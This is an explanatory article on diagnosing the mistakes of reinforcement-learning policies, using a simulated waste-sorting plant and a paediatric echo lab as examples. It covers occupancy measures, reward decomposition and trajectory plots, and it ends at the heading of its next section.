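# How to find out what kinds of mistakes a reinforcement-learning policy makes

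## What is a learned policy, and what does its accumulated reward measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a long series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. A designer writes a function that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens after each decision, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make the sum of these rewards as large as it can. The method became widely known through games such as Go and StarCraft II, and researchers have since applied it to robots, fusion reactors, the cooling of data centres and the training of language models. Before putting such a program to use, people usually measure how well it decides by adding up its rewards over a trial run. This sum makes programs easy to rank but doesn't show what a poor one gets wrong.

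### States, actions and policies

In a waste-sorting plant, storage containers slowly fill with plastic, and someone has to decide when to empty each one. The *state* is the information the decision can depend on, here how full each container is and how long the machines downstream will stay busy. An *action* is one of the options available at that moment, such as emptying the third container or doing nothing. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. People can write a policy by hand ("empty any container that holds 30 units"), and many plants run on such rules. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose many numerical settings the learning algorithm has tuned. It does the same job, but nobody can read the rule off the settings, so people have to watch the policy act to find out what it does.

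The policy makes decisions at a fixed interval, the *time step*. From a starting state $s_0$, it picks an action $a_0$ and receives a reward $r_0$, the plant moves to a new state $s_1$, and the cycle repeats. The record of all these states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. An *episode* is one run of the policy, which lasts for a fixed number of steps $T$ unless something ends it early, such as an accident that stops the plant. State changes are partly random, so the same policy can produce different trajectories from the same starting state. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

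Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues (2023), in *ContainerGym*, the study behind the plant example, write the aim of learning in the usual form. The algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that $\pi$ produces, $r$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the trajectories $\pi$ could produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps, which counts for 0.86 when $\gamma=0.99$.

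Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic plant, so researchers run the finished policy for several episodes, add up each episode's rewards without discounting, and report the mean as the *accumulated reward*. The 2023 study used 15 test episodes per policy, each lasting 600 two-minute steps, or 20 hours of plant time.

The "reward hypothesis" gives some philosophical support to judging a policy by one sum. It holds that whatever we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if it is true, the hypothesis is about what to maximise, and it doesn't imply that a person who sees only the final sum can work out how the policy reached it.

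Trial and error also takes many trials. The 2023 study trained each policy for up to five million time steps. In a real plant with one decision a minute, five million steps would take about nine and a half years, and the policy would make its early mistakes on real machinery. The researchers therefore trained their policies in a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state and the reward from the current state and action.

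They used three well-known learning algorithms:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) improves a policy through many small updates. In the version that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, recommended, an update gains nothing further by changing the probability of an action beyond a set fraction, for instance 20 per cent.
- **TRPO** (trust region policy optimization), PPO's predecessor, puts an explicit limit on how far the action probabilities may shift in one update, which takes heavier computation.
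- **DQN** (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the future reward that each available action would bring, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

PPO is still used well beyond factories. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it as the starting point for a new way of training language models.

### The waste-sorting plant

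In a sorting plant, machines separate packaging waste by material and drop each material into its own container. Conveyor belts connect the containers to a small number of presses, which squeeze the loose material into bales that other industries buy as raw material. *Volume Determination Challenges in Waste Sorting Facilities* (Maus, Zengeler and colleagues, 2024) examines data from three such plants in Europe. A typical container measured 10 by 2 by 1.8 metres. A bale of 1.4 cubic metres took about ten cubic metres of loose material, and could take thirty if the material was plastic film. A row of about ten ultrasonic sensors above each container estimated how full it was, but in some cases the sensors still showed a large amount of material after the container had emptied. Maus and colleagues describe the operators' task as finding a moment when belt and press are both free and the container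 holds enough for a whole number of bales.

ContainerGym, a simulator that four researchers at Ruhr University Bochum published in 2023, models this in simplified form. They estimated its parameters from plant data. The model has one type of press where the plant has two, and it leaves out downtime and several short processes. It has $n$ containers, each with its own material and a capacity of 40 volume units, and $m$ identical presses. The state consists of the volume $v_{i,t}$ in each container $i$ and a timer for each press that gives the seconds of work left. It doesn't include the fill rates or the best volumes for emptying, so a policy has to learn both during training.

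Material arrives in lumps and irregular flows, but over time the level in a container rises along a straight line. The model captures this with a random walk with upward drift:

$$v_{i,t+1}=\max\left(0,\;v_{i,t}+\alpha_i+\epsilon_{i,t}\right),\qquad \epsilon_{i,t}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_i^2).$$

At each step the container gains a fixed amount $\alpha_i$ plus a random amount $\epsilon_{i,t}$ from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the maximum keeps the volume from going negative. Without this floor at zero, a container would hold $k\alpha_i$ units on average $k$ steps after it was last emptied, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i\sqrt{k}$. A slow container takes more steps to reach its target, so more noise accumulates and, if both have equal noise per step, its arrival time is harder to predict than a fast container's. The noise term covers both uneven inflow and sensor errors.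 This is a simplification, because a sensor error in a real plant does not change how much plastic is in the container.

Some containers need up to five hours, or 300 one-minute steps, to reach their best volume, according to *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning* (Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2024), a follow-up on a plant with eleven containers and two presses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for emptying such a container at the right time is weighted by only about 0.05 when the container begins to fill.

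At each time step the policy chooses one action from the set $\{0,1,\dots,n\}$. Action 0 means do nothing, and action $i$ means empty container $i$. Emptying is all or nothing: the whole content goes to a free press and the volume drops to zero by the next step. A press that receives a volume $v$ from container $i$ is then busy for

$$g_i(v)=\beta_i+\lambda_i\left\lfloor v/b_i\right\rfloor$$

seconds. The press needs a fixed start-up time $\beta_i$, and after that a time $\lambda_i$ for each product (each bale) of size $b_i$. The brackets round down, because a press cannot make a fraction of a product. If every press is busy when the policy asks to empty a container, nothing happens and the container goes on filling. This is a *blocked request*. The researchers kept the time step, 60 or 120 seconds, shorter than the time any press needs for one product, since the scheduling problem could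 otherwise become trivial.

An episode ends after 1,500 steps in training and 600 in the tests, or as soon as any container reaches 40 units, which is called an *overflow*. In the real plant, an overflow means that people have to stop and restart the facility.

### The reward function

Each container has one or more *optimal volumes*, all of them multiples of the product size, and they differ in worth. When the policy empties a container that holds a volume $v>0$ and a press is free, the reward is a sum of bell curves, one around each optimal volume:

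$$r=r_{\text{pen}}+\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(h_j-r_{\text{pen}}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(v-v_j^{*})^2}{2w_j^2}\right),\qquad r_{\text{pen}}=-0.1.$$

The container has $q$ optimal volumes $v_j^{*}$. The height $h_j$ is the value of each volume, which is 1 for the best and less for the others. The width $w_j$ sets the tolerance for deviations from $v_j^{*}$.

| What happens in the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
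| The policy does nothing and no container overflows | 0 |
| The policy empties a container into a free press | the bell-curve value, between −0.1 and 1 |
| The policy makes a request while no press is free | −0.1 |
| The policy tries to empty a container that is already empty | −0.1 |
| A container reaches 40 units | −1, and the episode ends |

Under the bell curves, the reward falls quickly as emptying moves away from an optimum. Suppose a container's best optimum has height 1 and its other optima are too far away to matter. Emptying exactly at the optimum earns 1, while emptying one width away earns 0.57, two widths away 0.05, and three widths away -0.09. The reward reaches zero at about 2.2 widths, and beyond that the policy would have collected more by leaving the container alone for that step. This matches the plant's economics as Pendyala and colleagues describe them. Far from any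 optimum, running the press and handling the leftover material costs more than the product is worth.

Each emptying earns at most 1, so an accumulated reward of 50 requires at least 50 emptyings. If there were not many more than 50, most of them were well timed. A policy that never empties a container scores −1, because it receives a reward of 0 at each step until the first container overflows.

An overflow ends the episode and carries a penalty of 1, which is no larger than the reward for one perfect emptying. Most of the drop in total reward comes from the rewards that the policy can no longer collect. An overflow at step 50 of 600 therefore lowers the total far more than one at step 590, although the operators would have to stop and restart the plant in either case.

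The Bochum group has tried several other reward designs. For the first stage of their 2024 training scheme, Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers raised the overflow penalty to 30 and added a reward at every step for containers on their way to the best volume, whatever the policy was doing. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) built a newer simulator on top of ContainerGym in which a blocked request carries no penalty beyond the wasted time step, and a fuller set of containers continuously earns a small reward. The same behaviour would get a different total under each design. An accumulated reward measures how well a policy does according to one particular reward function, so totals are comparable only when that function, the episode length and the plant layout are the same.

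### Why waiting pays, and why it is risky

The heights $h_j$ are greater for larger volumes because large batches use the presses more efficiently. Suppose a container's material makes two products. The policy can empty it once at $2b_i$, which occupies a press for $\beta_i+2\lambda_i$ seconds, or twice at $b_i$, which takes $2\beta_i+2\lambda_i$. The second way yields the same output but uses more energy and adds a start-up of $\beta_i$ seconds, during which no other container can use the press. The plant data suggest that large batches are also more predictable. Maus and colleagues found that the ratio between the volume on the belt and the sensors' estimate for the container varied less when an emptying yielded more bales.

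The capacity limit, however, restricts how long a container can wait. *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* (Pendyala and Glasmachers, 2025) uses a more recent version of the model, in which each container has two optimal volumes, a better one at around 60 to 75 per cent of capacity and a fallback at around 30 to 40 per cent. With a capacity of 40 units, the better one lies between 24 and 30, which leaves 10 to 16 units of room. A container that has reached its best volume $v^{*}$ can wait for about $(40-v^{*})/\alpha_i$ more steps before it overflows, or fewer if the random inflow is high. If all presses stay busy for longer than that, no action can keep the episode from failing.

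If every container had its own press, this would never come up, and the best policy would be to empty each container at its best volume. But presses are large and expensive, and the layout of the conveyor belts allows only a few of them, so in real plants many containers share them. Eventually several containers approach their best volumes at the same time. By then it may be too late, because the time to act was earlier, when a press was free and one of the containers was near its lower optimum. Pendyala and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy has to consider the levels and fill rates of all the containers and possibly empty some of them early.

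This makes mistakes hard to recognise from the reward. An early emptying is good planning if it keeps a press free for a crowded half-hour, but wasteful on a quiet afternoon. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the volume and on whether a press was free. Any difference appears later, if at all, in the subsequent rewards that are added to the sum.

Accumulated reward alone gives the people who run the plant little basis for a decision. The 2024 study describes a handwritten rule, close to the semi-automated one the facility uses, that empties each container at its target volume where possible and at 37 units in an emergency. An operator can read that rule, object to it or change the 37 to a 36. Maus and colleagues say handwritten rules still dominate in industry partly because they are open to inspection, reliable and easy to deploy. In their simulator, such a rule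 also scored higher than every learned policy.

A neural network has no such rule for operators to read. Pendyala and colleagues wrote that they added plotting tools to the simulator because operators want to "understand" a policy before they put it into production. Operators cannot get this understanding from the accumulated reward, they wrote, because it "treats all mistakes uniformly".

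## Why can policies with the same total reward make different mistakes?

A policy's total reward can be computed by counting how often it takes each action in each state, multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the products. The counts show which mistakes the policy makes, but many different sets of counts give the same total, so the total doesn't determine the mistakes.

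### The occupancy measure

Let $N^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ can expect to be in state $s$ and take action $a$:

$$N^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

This function is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The expected accumulated reward is its product with the reward function:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]=\sum_{s,a}N^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

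Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the possible next states. If an episode ends early, the remaining steps count as zero. Volumes in the plant vary continuously, so we either round them into narrow bins or replace the sum with an integral. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the same product for episodes of fixed length. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a discounted version, in which a visit at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$.

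The occupancy measure still tells us how the policy chooses actions in every state it visits. The probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ is $N^{\pi}(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $N^{\pi}(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$. We lose this information only in the next step, when we multiply each $N^{\pi}(s,a)$ by its reward and add up the results.

In the setting of Karwowski and colleagues, the possible occupancy measures form a region of up to $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For example, a system with one container, whose volume is sorted into 40 one-unit bins, and a press that is either free or busy has 80 states. With two actions in each state, the region has up to 80 dimensions. Fixing the total reward imposes one linear equation, which removes one dimension and leaves up to 79 in which behaviour can vary without changing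 the total.

A policy with the highest possible total reward makes no mistakes that reduce its reward, although several different policies may share that total. The total therefore leaves the kind of mistake unclear only for policies that fall short of the maximum. In the 2023 plant study, every policy fell short, because no algorithm found the optimal policy even when every container had its own press.

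### Three policies that score 5.0

The following example is constructed, but it uses the plant's reward function. A slow container gains 0.1 units per step and receives 300 units over 3,000 steps. Its product size is 10. It has two optimal volumes, 30 with a height of 1 and 20 with a height of 1/3, and both bell curves have a width of about 2.14. Emptying halfway between them, at 25, then pays

$$-0.1+(1.1+0.433)\,e^{-25/(2\cdot 2.14^2)}\approx 0.$$

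Other containers share the press, and their rewards are the same in all three cases.

| Policy | Emptyings | Blocked requests | Accumulated reward | Products | Leftover units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 at volume 20 | 0 | 15 × 1/3 = 5.0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 5 at 30 and 6 at 25 | 0 | 5 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 5.0 | 27 | 30 |
| C | 10 at 30 | 50 | 10 × 1 − 50 × 0.1 = 5.0 | 30 | 0 |

(Policy C makes five blocked requests before each emptying. The container gains half a unit in that time, which the example ignores.)

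The best possible total is 10, so each policy earns half of what it could. Policy A starts the press 15 times to make what Policy C makes with 10 starts. Policy B leaves five units over at each of its six bad emptyings, and a real plant would have to send them back to the container, using considerable energy. Policy C empties at exactly the right volume, but it repeatedly tries to use the press while it is busy. At 30 units, the container would overflow after about 100 more steps, so a longer queue at the press could stop the plant.

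Something close to this happened in the 2023 experiments. With eleven containers and eleven presses, the best PPO policy averaged 47.75 over 15 test episodes and the best TRPO policy averaged 50.55. The standard deviation across episodes was about 11, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 4, and the gap of 2.8 is too small to rank the policies. Yet Pendyala and colleagues found that a particularly high share of PPO's emptyings earned negative rewards, which they traced to the policy emptying slow-filling containers too early. TRPO had the fewest negative rewards of the three algorithms.

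Policies with similar total reward can also behave differently in tasks with continuous actions. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compares versions of PPO on two control tasks by how close their actions are to the limits of the allowed range. The versions ranked in the same order by this measure on both tasks, but in a different order by total reward, so reward was not a consistent guide to how they acted. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similar behaviour across training runs a goal of learning, alongside high total reward.

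### Three faults and their repairs

Pendyala and colleagues name three ways in which a policy in the plant can earn a low reward:

- It systematically empties containers too early, and so stays at a local optimum, as Policy A does at 20.
- It empties at volumes that aren't whole multiples of the product size, as Policy B does at 25.
- It lets too many containers reach their best volume at the same time, which overloads the presses. Policy C's blocked requests are a sign of this.

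They add that once the policy has a basic strategy for each container, overloading is typically the mistake that remains. The categories overlap. For example, an emptying at 25 is earlier than one at 30, but it belongs under wrong amounts because it leaves material over. The list also has no entry for emptying too late, which the group's 2025 study counted separately as the share of emptyings more than five units above the container's better optimum.

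Each mistake needs a different fix. Policy A has to wait longer, Policy B has to aim more precisely, and Policy C's plant needs someone or something to plan the use of the press. If the designer narrows the bell curves to a width of 1, an emptying at 25 gets a reward of −0.1, and Policy B's total drops to 4.4. Policies A and C still score 5.0, so this change does not penalize their mistakes. If the designer instead subtracts 0.1 for every emptying, the totals become 3.5 for A, 3.9 for B and 4.0 for C. Policy A's total now drops the most, as it should, but the penalty does not address blocked requests.

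Policy C is the hardest case. The reward function already penalises each blocked request, but the penalty comes only when it is too late to keep a press free.

The Bochum group's later work followed this division. In their 2024 training scheme, Pendyala and colleagues put a small penalty on every emptying, even a well-timed one, so that the policy would wait for fuller containers. Because the bell curve is rather flat at the top, they also added a "precision reward", which gives 1 within half a unit of the best volume and −0.1 everywhere else. The resulting policy emptied containers 56 times, compared with 62 for a PPO policy trained on the plain bell curve, and did so much closer to the best volumes. The scheme also changed several other things, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty or the precision reward.

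Neither addition solved the competition for the presses, so *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* adds a separate program that predicts collisions between pairs of containers and overrides the policy when it would otherwise do nothing. With seven containers and one press, the policy with the fewest collisions emptied each container an average of 20.0 times without this program, while the corresponding policy with the program emptied each one 25.6 times. The program reduced collisions, but it also undid some of the waiting that the policy had learned in training. Someone who knew only that the total reward was low might teach the policy to wait longer, which could make overloading worse because more containers would be near their best volumes at once.

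### Broader classifications

The 2023 list sorts mistakes by what the policy does. Bista (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts them by where they originate, which may be the reward, the simulator, the observations, the actions, the learning algorithm, the evaluation or the deployment. Bista points out that the same symptom can come from several of these, so the second classification suggests possible causes for a mistake identified with the first. Premature emptying, for example, may occur because the policy never learned to wait for a delayed reward, or because a faulty sensor reports a container as fuller than it is. If the sensor is at fault, the policy's rule is sound and more training would not help.

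*WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators, divides failures more coarsely into planning failures, such as a poor target or a poor order of steps, and execution failures, in which the policy has a suitable subgoal but doesn't achieve it. Policies A and C would fall under planning. Policy B's counts alone don't show whether it was aiming at 30 and missed, which would be an execution failure, or had settled on 25 as a target, which would be a planning failure.

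*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts 6,967 mistakes by language-model agents into 78 types and ten families. People usually judge such agents by whether they pass or fail a task, which the researchers call "a single bit". This is a total reward with only two possible values, so even more combinations of mistakes share the same total. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly resulted from earlier mistakes. The mistakes that started a failure tended to be in reasoning and planning, so fixing the most common type first would often have left the cause in place.

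Their work also gives a reason to keep a classification short. Two language models that labelled the mistakes independently agreed fairly well on the family of mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Their kappa for the exact type was only 0.30. A short list may also cover many of the mistakes. *MiRL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents against specific errors, found that a few error types accounted for about half of all faulty steps and recurred across many environments.

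### Would a better reward function remove the problem?

If the reward function hides mistakes, the obvious response is to write a better one. For training this can help a great deal, as the 2024 plant policy shows. But the plain bell-curve reward was not wrong to begin with. Pendyala and colleagues wrote that it "in principle" encodes everything the policy needs to know, and policies trained on it still made all these mistakes. Even after three phases of redesigned rewards, according to *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*, the policy showed no signs of having learned about collisions. (A reward function can also be wrong, so that a policy scores well while doing the wrong thing, but that is a different problem.)

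For diagnosis, a new reward function only changes which policies tie, because the total is still a sum of counts times rewards. The charge of 0.1 per emptying separates A, B and C, but a policy that empties ten times at 30 and makes 55 blocked requests would now score 10 − 1 − 5.5 = 3.5, the same as Policy A.

A more promising idea is to keep the parts of the reward separate. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) groups rewards into types that people can understand and writes the total as

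$$r(s,a)=\sum_{c}r_c(s,a),$$

with one term for each type $c$. The policy still maximises the total, but a person can look at a bar for each type to see what it expects to gain or lose by an action. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues for keeping the parts separate during learning as well, partly because some good compromises between goals are not the best choice under any fixed weighting of them. More recently, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split the reward function into parts and also breaks the expected reward down by when it will arrive. Bista recommends plotting the parts separately as a routine check.

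In the constructed example, the natural split is between rewards for emptying and penalties for blocked requests. Policy C then stands out, with 10 and −5. Policies A and B both have 5 and 0, so they remain tied. The reason is the same as before, because each part is itself a sum,

$$\sum_{s,a}N^{\pi}(s,a)\,r_c(s,a),$$

and different counts can produce the same value. Each additional part imposes at most one more equation on a region that may have a great many dimensions.

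One could add a metric such as the average distance between an emptying and the nearest optimal volume. This is 0 for A, about 2.7 for B and 0 for C, so combined with the split reward it distinguishes all three. The 2025 plant study reports other useful metrics, including the time the press stands idle and the number of steps spent in a collision. But choosing useful metrics requires knowing beforehand which mistakes to look for.

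Splitting further, until every emptying volume has its own part, just gives the number of emptyings at each volume. Policy A has 15 at 20, and Policy B has five at 30 and six at 25. Plotting the volumes is then simpler. Policy C would look flawless in that plot because a blocked request empties nothing. Its fault appears only in a record that includes the requests and the state of the press.

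## What does a plot of a single episode show?

A trajectory plot shows one episode on a single time axis, so we can see what state the plant was in at each moment, what the policy did and what followed. For the waste-sorting plant, the plot includes each container's volume, the policy's requests, the rewards and the time each press still needs.

### Building the plot

The test program first records the episode. At every time step, it saves the volumes and press timers before the policy acts, then the action and the reward. The order matters because simulators usually return the new state after each action, when a container that the policy has just emptied is already at zero. The program should also save the final state, because an overflow appears only there.

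In the constructed example, the log for Policy C's slow container could look like this around the first emptying. Each time step is 60 seconds, and another container is using the only press.

| Step | Volume | Press time left | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 295 | 29.5 | 290 s | empty | −0.1 |
| 296 | 29.6 | 230 s | empty | −0.1 |
| 297 | 29.7 | 170 s | empty | −0.1 |
| 298 | 29.8 | 110 s | empty | −0.1 |
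| 299 | 29.9 | 50 s | empty | −0.1 |
| 300 | 30.0 | 0 s | empty | 1 |

The rewards alone don't explain the first five rows, because a request to empty an empty container also earns −0.1, and an emptying far from any optimal volume earns nearly the same. We need the press time to tell these cases apart.

If other software can change the policy's choice, the log needs to include both the original choice and the action the plant carried out. In their 2024 tests, for example, Pendyala and colleagues used action masking, which can remove emptying from the options while all presses are busy. With such a mask, the log would show no blocked requests from a policy like C. The collision program in *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* instead changes some decisions to wait into emptyings.

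The plot then consists of four panels, one above the other:

1. The top panel has one line per container, which climbs as material arrives and drops to zero when the policy empties it. Dashed horizontal lines mark the optimal volumes and the capacity of 40.
2. The second panel has one row per container, with a mark for each request. A filled mark means that a press took the content, and a hollow one means a blocked request.
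3. The third panel shows the rewards as bars. In their 2023 plots, Pendyala and colleagues left out rewards of zero, which most steps earn.
4. The bottom panel has one line per press for the remaining time. The line jumps up when a container's content arrives, falls by 60 seconds per step and stays at zero while the press is idle.

The 2024 study has a plot of this kind for eleven containers and two presses, comparing a PPO policy trained on the plain bell-curve reward with the policy from the group's staged training scheme. Pendyala and colleagues found that the first policy seemed to behave reasonably, but its rewards swung widely because it emptied containers at the wrong times. The staged policy's rewards stayed close to the maximum.

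### What policies A, B and C look like

Policy A's volume line rises to 20 and drops 15 times, once every 200 steps, always well short of the dashed line at 30. This may not be a mistake, because emptying a container early can keep a press free for another one. The container would have needed another 100 steps to reach 30, so we look at the other panels around that time. If the press stood idle and no other container was close to its best volume, Policy A could have waited.

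Only the volume panel shows policy B's problem, because its teeth there have two heights, five at 30 and six at 25. An emptying at 25 earns about zero, so a reward panel that omits zero rewards shows five perfect emptyings and no bad ones. The press panel doesn't help either, since a press makes two products from either 20 or 25 units.

In Policy C's volume panel, ten teeth all end at 30, as they would for a perfect policy. The other three panels show the fault. Five hollow marks come before each filled one, with five small negative rewards below them and a press line that has not yet reached zero. These marks are easy to miss. If 3,000 steps share a plot 1,500 pixels wide, five steps take up less than three pixels, so one has to zoom in or print the number of blocked requests beside each emptying. It also helps to colour the press line by the container whose material is in the press, because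 the policy might have emptied that container at another time.

### Choosing an episode

A typical episode is a sensible start. *ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019), a tool for following training runs, divides each run into bins and displays the episode with the median reward from each. With 15 test episodes, the median is the eighth when they are ranked by total reward. But an episode with a median total can still show unusual behaviour, for the same reason that A, B and C tie, so it is worth checking that its numbers of emptyings and blocked requests are ordinary too.

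The 2024 plant plot shows the best of 15 training runs. This is a fair way to show what a training method can achieve, but an operator will usually learn more from the worst episode. If several episodes end in an overflow, we can line them up so that every overflow falls at time zero, then compare the steps before it. The plot should reach back at least to the last moment when a press was free, because that was the policy's last chance to prevent the overflow. In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) planned this kind of alignment for their tool, to compare behaviour before and after an event.

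Eleven volume lines in one panel are already hard to follow. One remedy is to give each container a thin horizontal strip whose colour at each step shows how full it is. Jaunet and colleagues drew 128 such strips over 525 steps, and estimated that each step's cell in a strip becomes smaller than a pixel beyond about 1,200 steps and 1,000 strips.

If there are too many episodes to read one by one, a program can shrink each to a thumbnail. Saldanha and colleagues had almost 7,000 episodes from a single task, in which a car has to get up a steep hill. Their program compresses the state at each step to two numbers and draws the episode as a small curve, which they call a "squiggle". Similar behaviour gives similar shapes, so a person can open one episode of each shape. In a task where a pendulum has to stand upright, they found three successful strategies this way: one swing to the top, two swings,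 or staying balanced if it started there. A squiggle doesn't show the value of a particular variable, such as a volume, so the full plot is still necessary afterwards.

### A day in a heart-ultrasound laboratory

When all episodes follow the same clock, we can also average them at each time of day. Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, did this for a simulated laboratory that examines children's and unborn babies' hearts. They built the simulator from one week of records for 184 patients at a children's hospital at Stanford. The simulated laboratory has seven rooms, six sonographers (who do the examinations) and 38 scheduled patients a day, about a tenth of whom don't come. Only one room and four sonographers can handle fetal examinations.

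Every minute, a policy decides which waiting patients to send to a free room and sonographer. The researchers trained a DQN-type policy on 30,000 simulated days and compared it with four handwritten rules. The first rule serves patients who came on time and then those who came late, in order of waiting time. The second also takes early arrivals if there is capacity left. The other two work in the same way but reserve a room and a sonographer for fetal examinations. The reward is a penalty that accumulates every minute:

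| Situation | Penalty per minute |
|---|---|
| A patient who came on time is waiting | 4 |
| A patient who came late is waiting | 2 |
| Either of them waits while a suitable room and sonographer are free | 10 more |
| A patient is still waiting after 5 p.m. | 10 more |
| A patient is still waiting or under examination after 7 p.m. | 50 more |

Over 365 simulated days, average waiting times were similar under all five policies, but the average penalty by time of day differed. Until 5 p.m., the learned policy's penalty curve resembled those of the two rules without reservations, and after 5 p.m. it was higher. The two rules with reservations had the opposite pattern, with much higher penalties between 10:30 a.m. and 5 p.m. and lower ones afterwards.

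At 5 p.m., the penalty for a waiting patient rises from 4 to 14 a minute if the patient came on time, and from 2 to 12 if the patient came late. A slightly longer queue could therefore go unnoticed all afternoon and then stand out, so the plot does not show that the learned policy starts to behave badly at 5 p.m. Plotting the number of waiting patients, as Sun and colleagues did for the handwritten rules, would show whether the queue was already longer. They suspect that the cause lies earlier in the day, because the discount factor of 0.99 makes late penalties count for little in earlier decisions. A penalty due at 5 p.m. has only 30 per cent of its weight in a decision made at 3 p.m., and 5 per cent in one made at noon.

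They also plotted single days. For each state that occurred under the second rule, they computed the action the learned policy would have taken, then plotted the difference between the two actions along with both penalties. On more than 80 per cent of days, the actions did not differ. Since every policy faced the same simulated patients, the penalties should also have been identical on those days. The gap between the average curves must then come from fewer than a fifth of the days, which the averages alone don't show.

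On one of the four days the researchers show, the learned policy left an early patient waiting at 8 a.m. whom the second rule would have served. On another, at 12:52 p.m., it accepted one late patient where the rule accepted two. The researchers think the policy holds back capacity at busy times for patients who will arrive on time. However, the comparison covers only one decision at a time and doesn't include the queues that the learned policy's own choices would create. All the results come from a single training run.

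### Interactive tools

A printed plot shows only the episode and panels that someone chose in advance, whereas an interactive tool lets the reader move from a suspicious moment to its context. Jaunet and colleagues built one such tool, DRLViz, for policies with a memory. They tested it on a policy that had to collect four items in a fixed order in a maze based on the video game Doom. The user moves a slider through the episode to see the policy's camera image, its position on a map, the contents of its memory and the probability of each action at each moment.

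One expert noticed a stretch of almost 15 steps in which the policy chose "right" every time. The replay showed that it was turning around in a dead end. He then found a second such stretch in the same dead end and concluded that the policy's memory held no record of the place. The action panel alone would have shown the repetition but not the reason for it. Jaunet and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses that need statistical tests outside the tool.

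Vizarel, another early tool, makes it easier to move between episodes. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes the first version, in which a user can call up any episode by its number and move all views to the same step. Recording the data takes two extra lines of code. The tool also has a map on which every recorded step is a point and similar steps lie close together. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) links this map to the other views. Selecting a point opens the episode it came from, and drawing a loop around a group of points shows how often the policy took each action there. In the plant, a user could select all the moments when a container was nearly full and the press was busy, and see whether Policy C regularly made requests then. Deshpande and colleagues point out that the map needs enough episodes to cover the states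 that matter.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each object on the screen contributed to a policy's output, and repeated the measurement on the same 50 images as training went on. (Their "trajectory" is the course of this measure over training, not the record of an episode.) In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, PPO and QR-DQN, a relative of DQN, both scored about 400. The bricks accounted for about 20 per cent of the measured attention in PPO and 60 per cent in QR-DQN. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, QR-DQN's score collapsed, while PPO's hardly changed. An ordinary trajectory plot would probably have missed this weakness, because it shows what the policy did but not which parts of the image it relied on.

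### One episode is an anecdote

Beylier and colleagues repeated their measurements because people who interpret a few selected images are prone to "post-hoc storytelling". They cite an earlier review in which only 7 per cent of claims about what a policy was doing had experimental support. Trajectory plots carry the same risk, because a plot of eleven containers over 600 steps nearly always contains some event that seems to explain a bad result.

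A single episode can also miss a serious fault. If a policy causes an overflow in one out of ten episodes, one randomly chosen episode has a 10 per cent chance of including an overflow, while 15 independent episodes have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one. The plain PPO policy that looked reasonable in the 2024 plot violated the safety limit on volume in 27 per cent of its actions over 15 episodes, compared with 1.7 per cent for the policy from the staged scheme.

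Slow-filling containers are the hardest to judge from a single episode. A container that takes 300 steps to reach its best volume can do so only twice in a 600-step test episode, and two emptyings are too few to show whether a mistake is systematic. In 2023, Pendyala and colleagues saw in one episode that a PPO policy emptied its two slowest containers too early. They then found the same pattern in the emptying volumes from 15 episodes.

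## What does the cumulative distribution of actions show?

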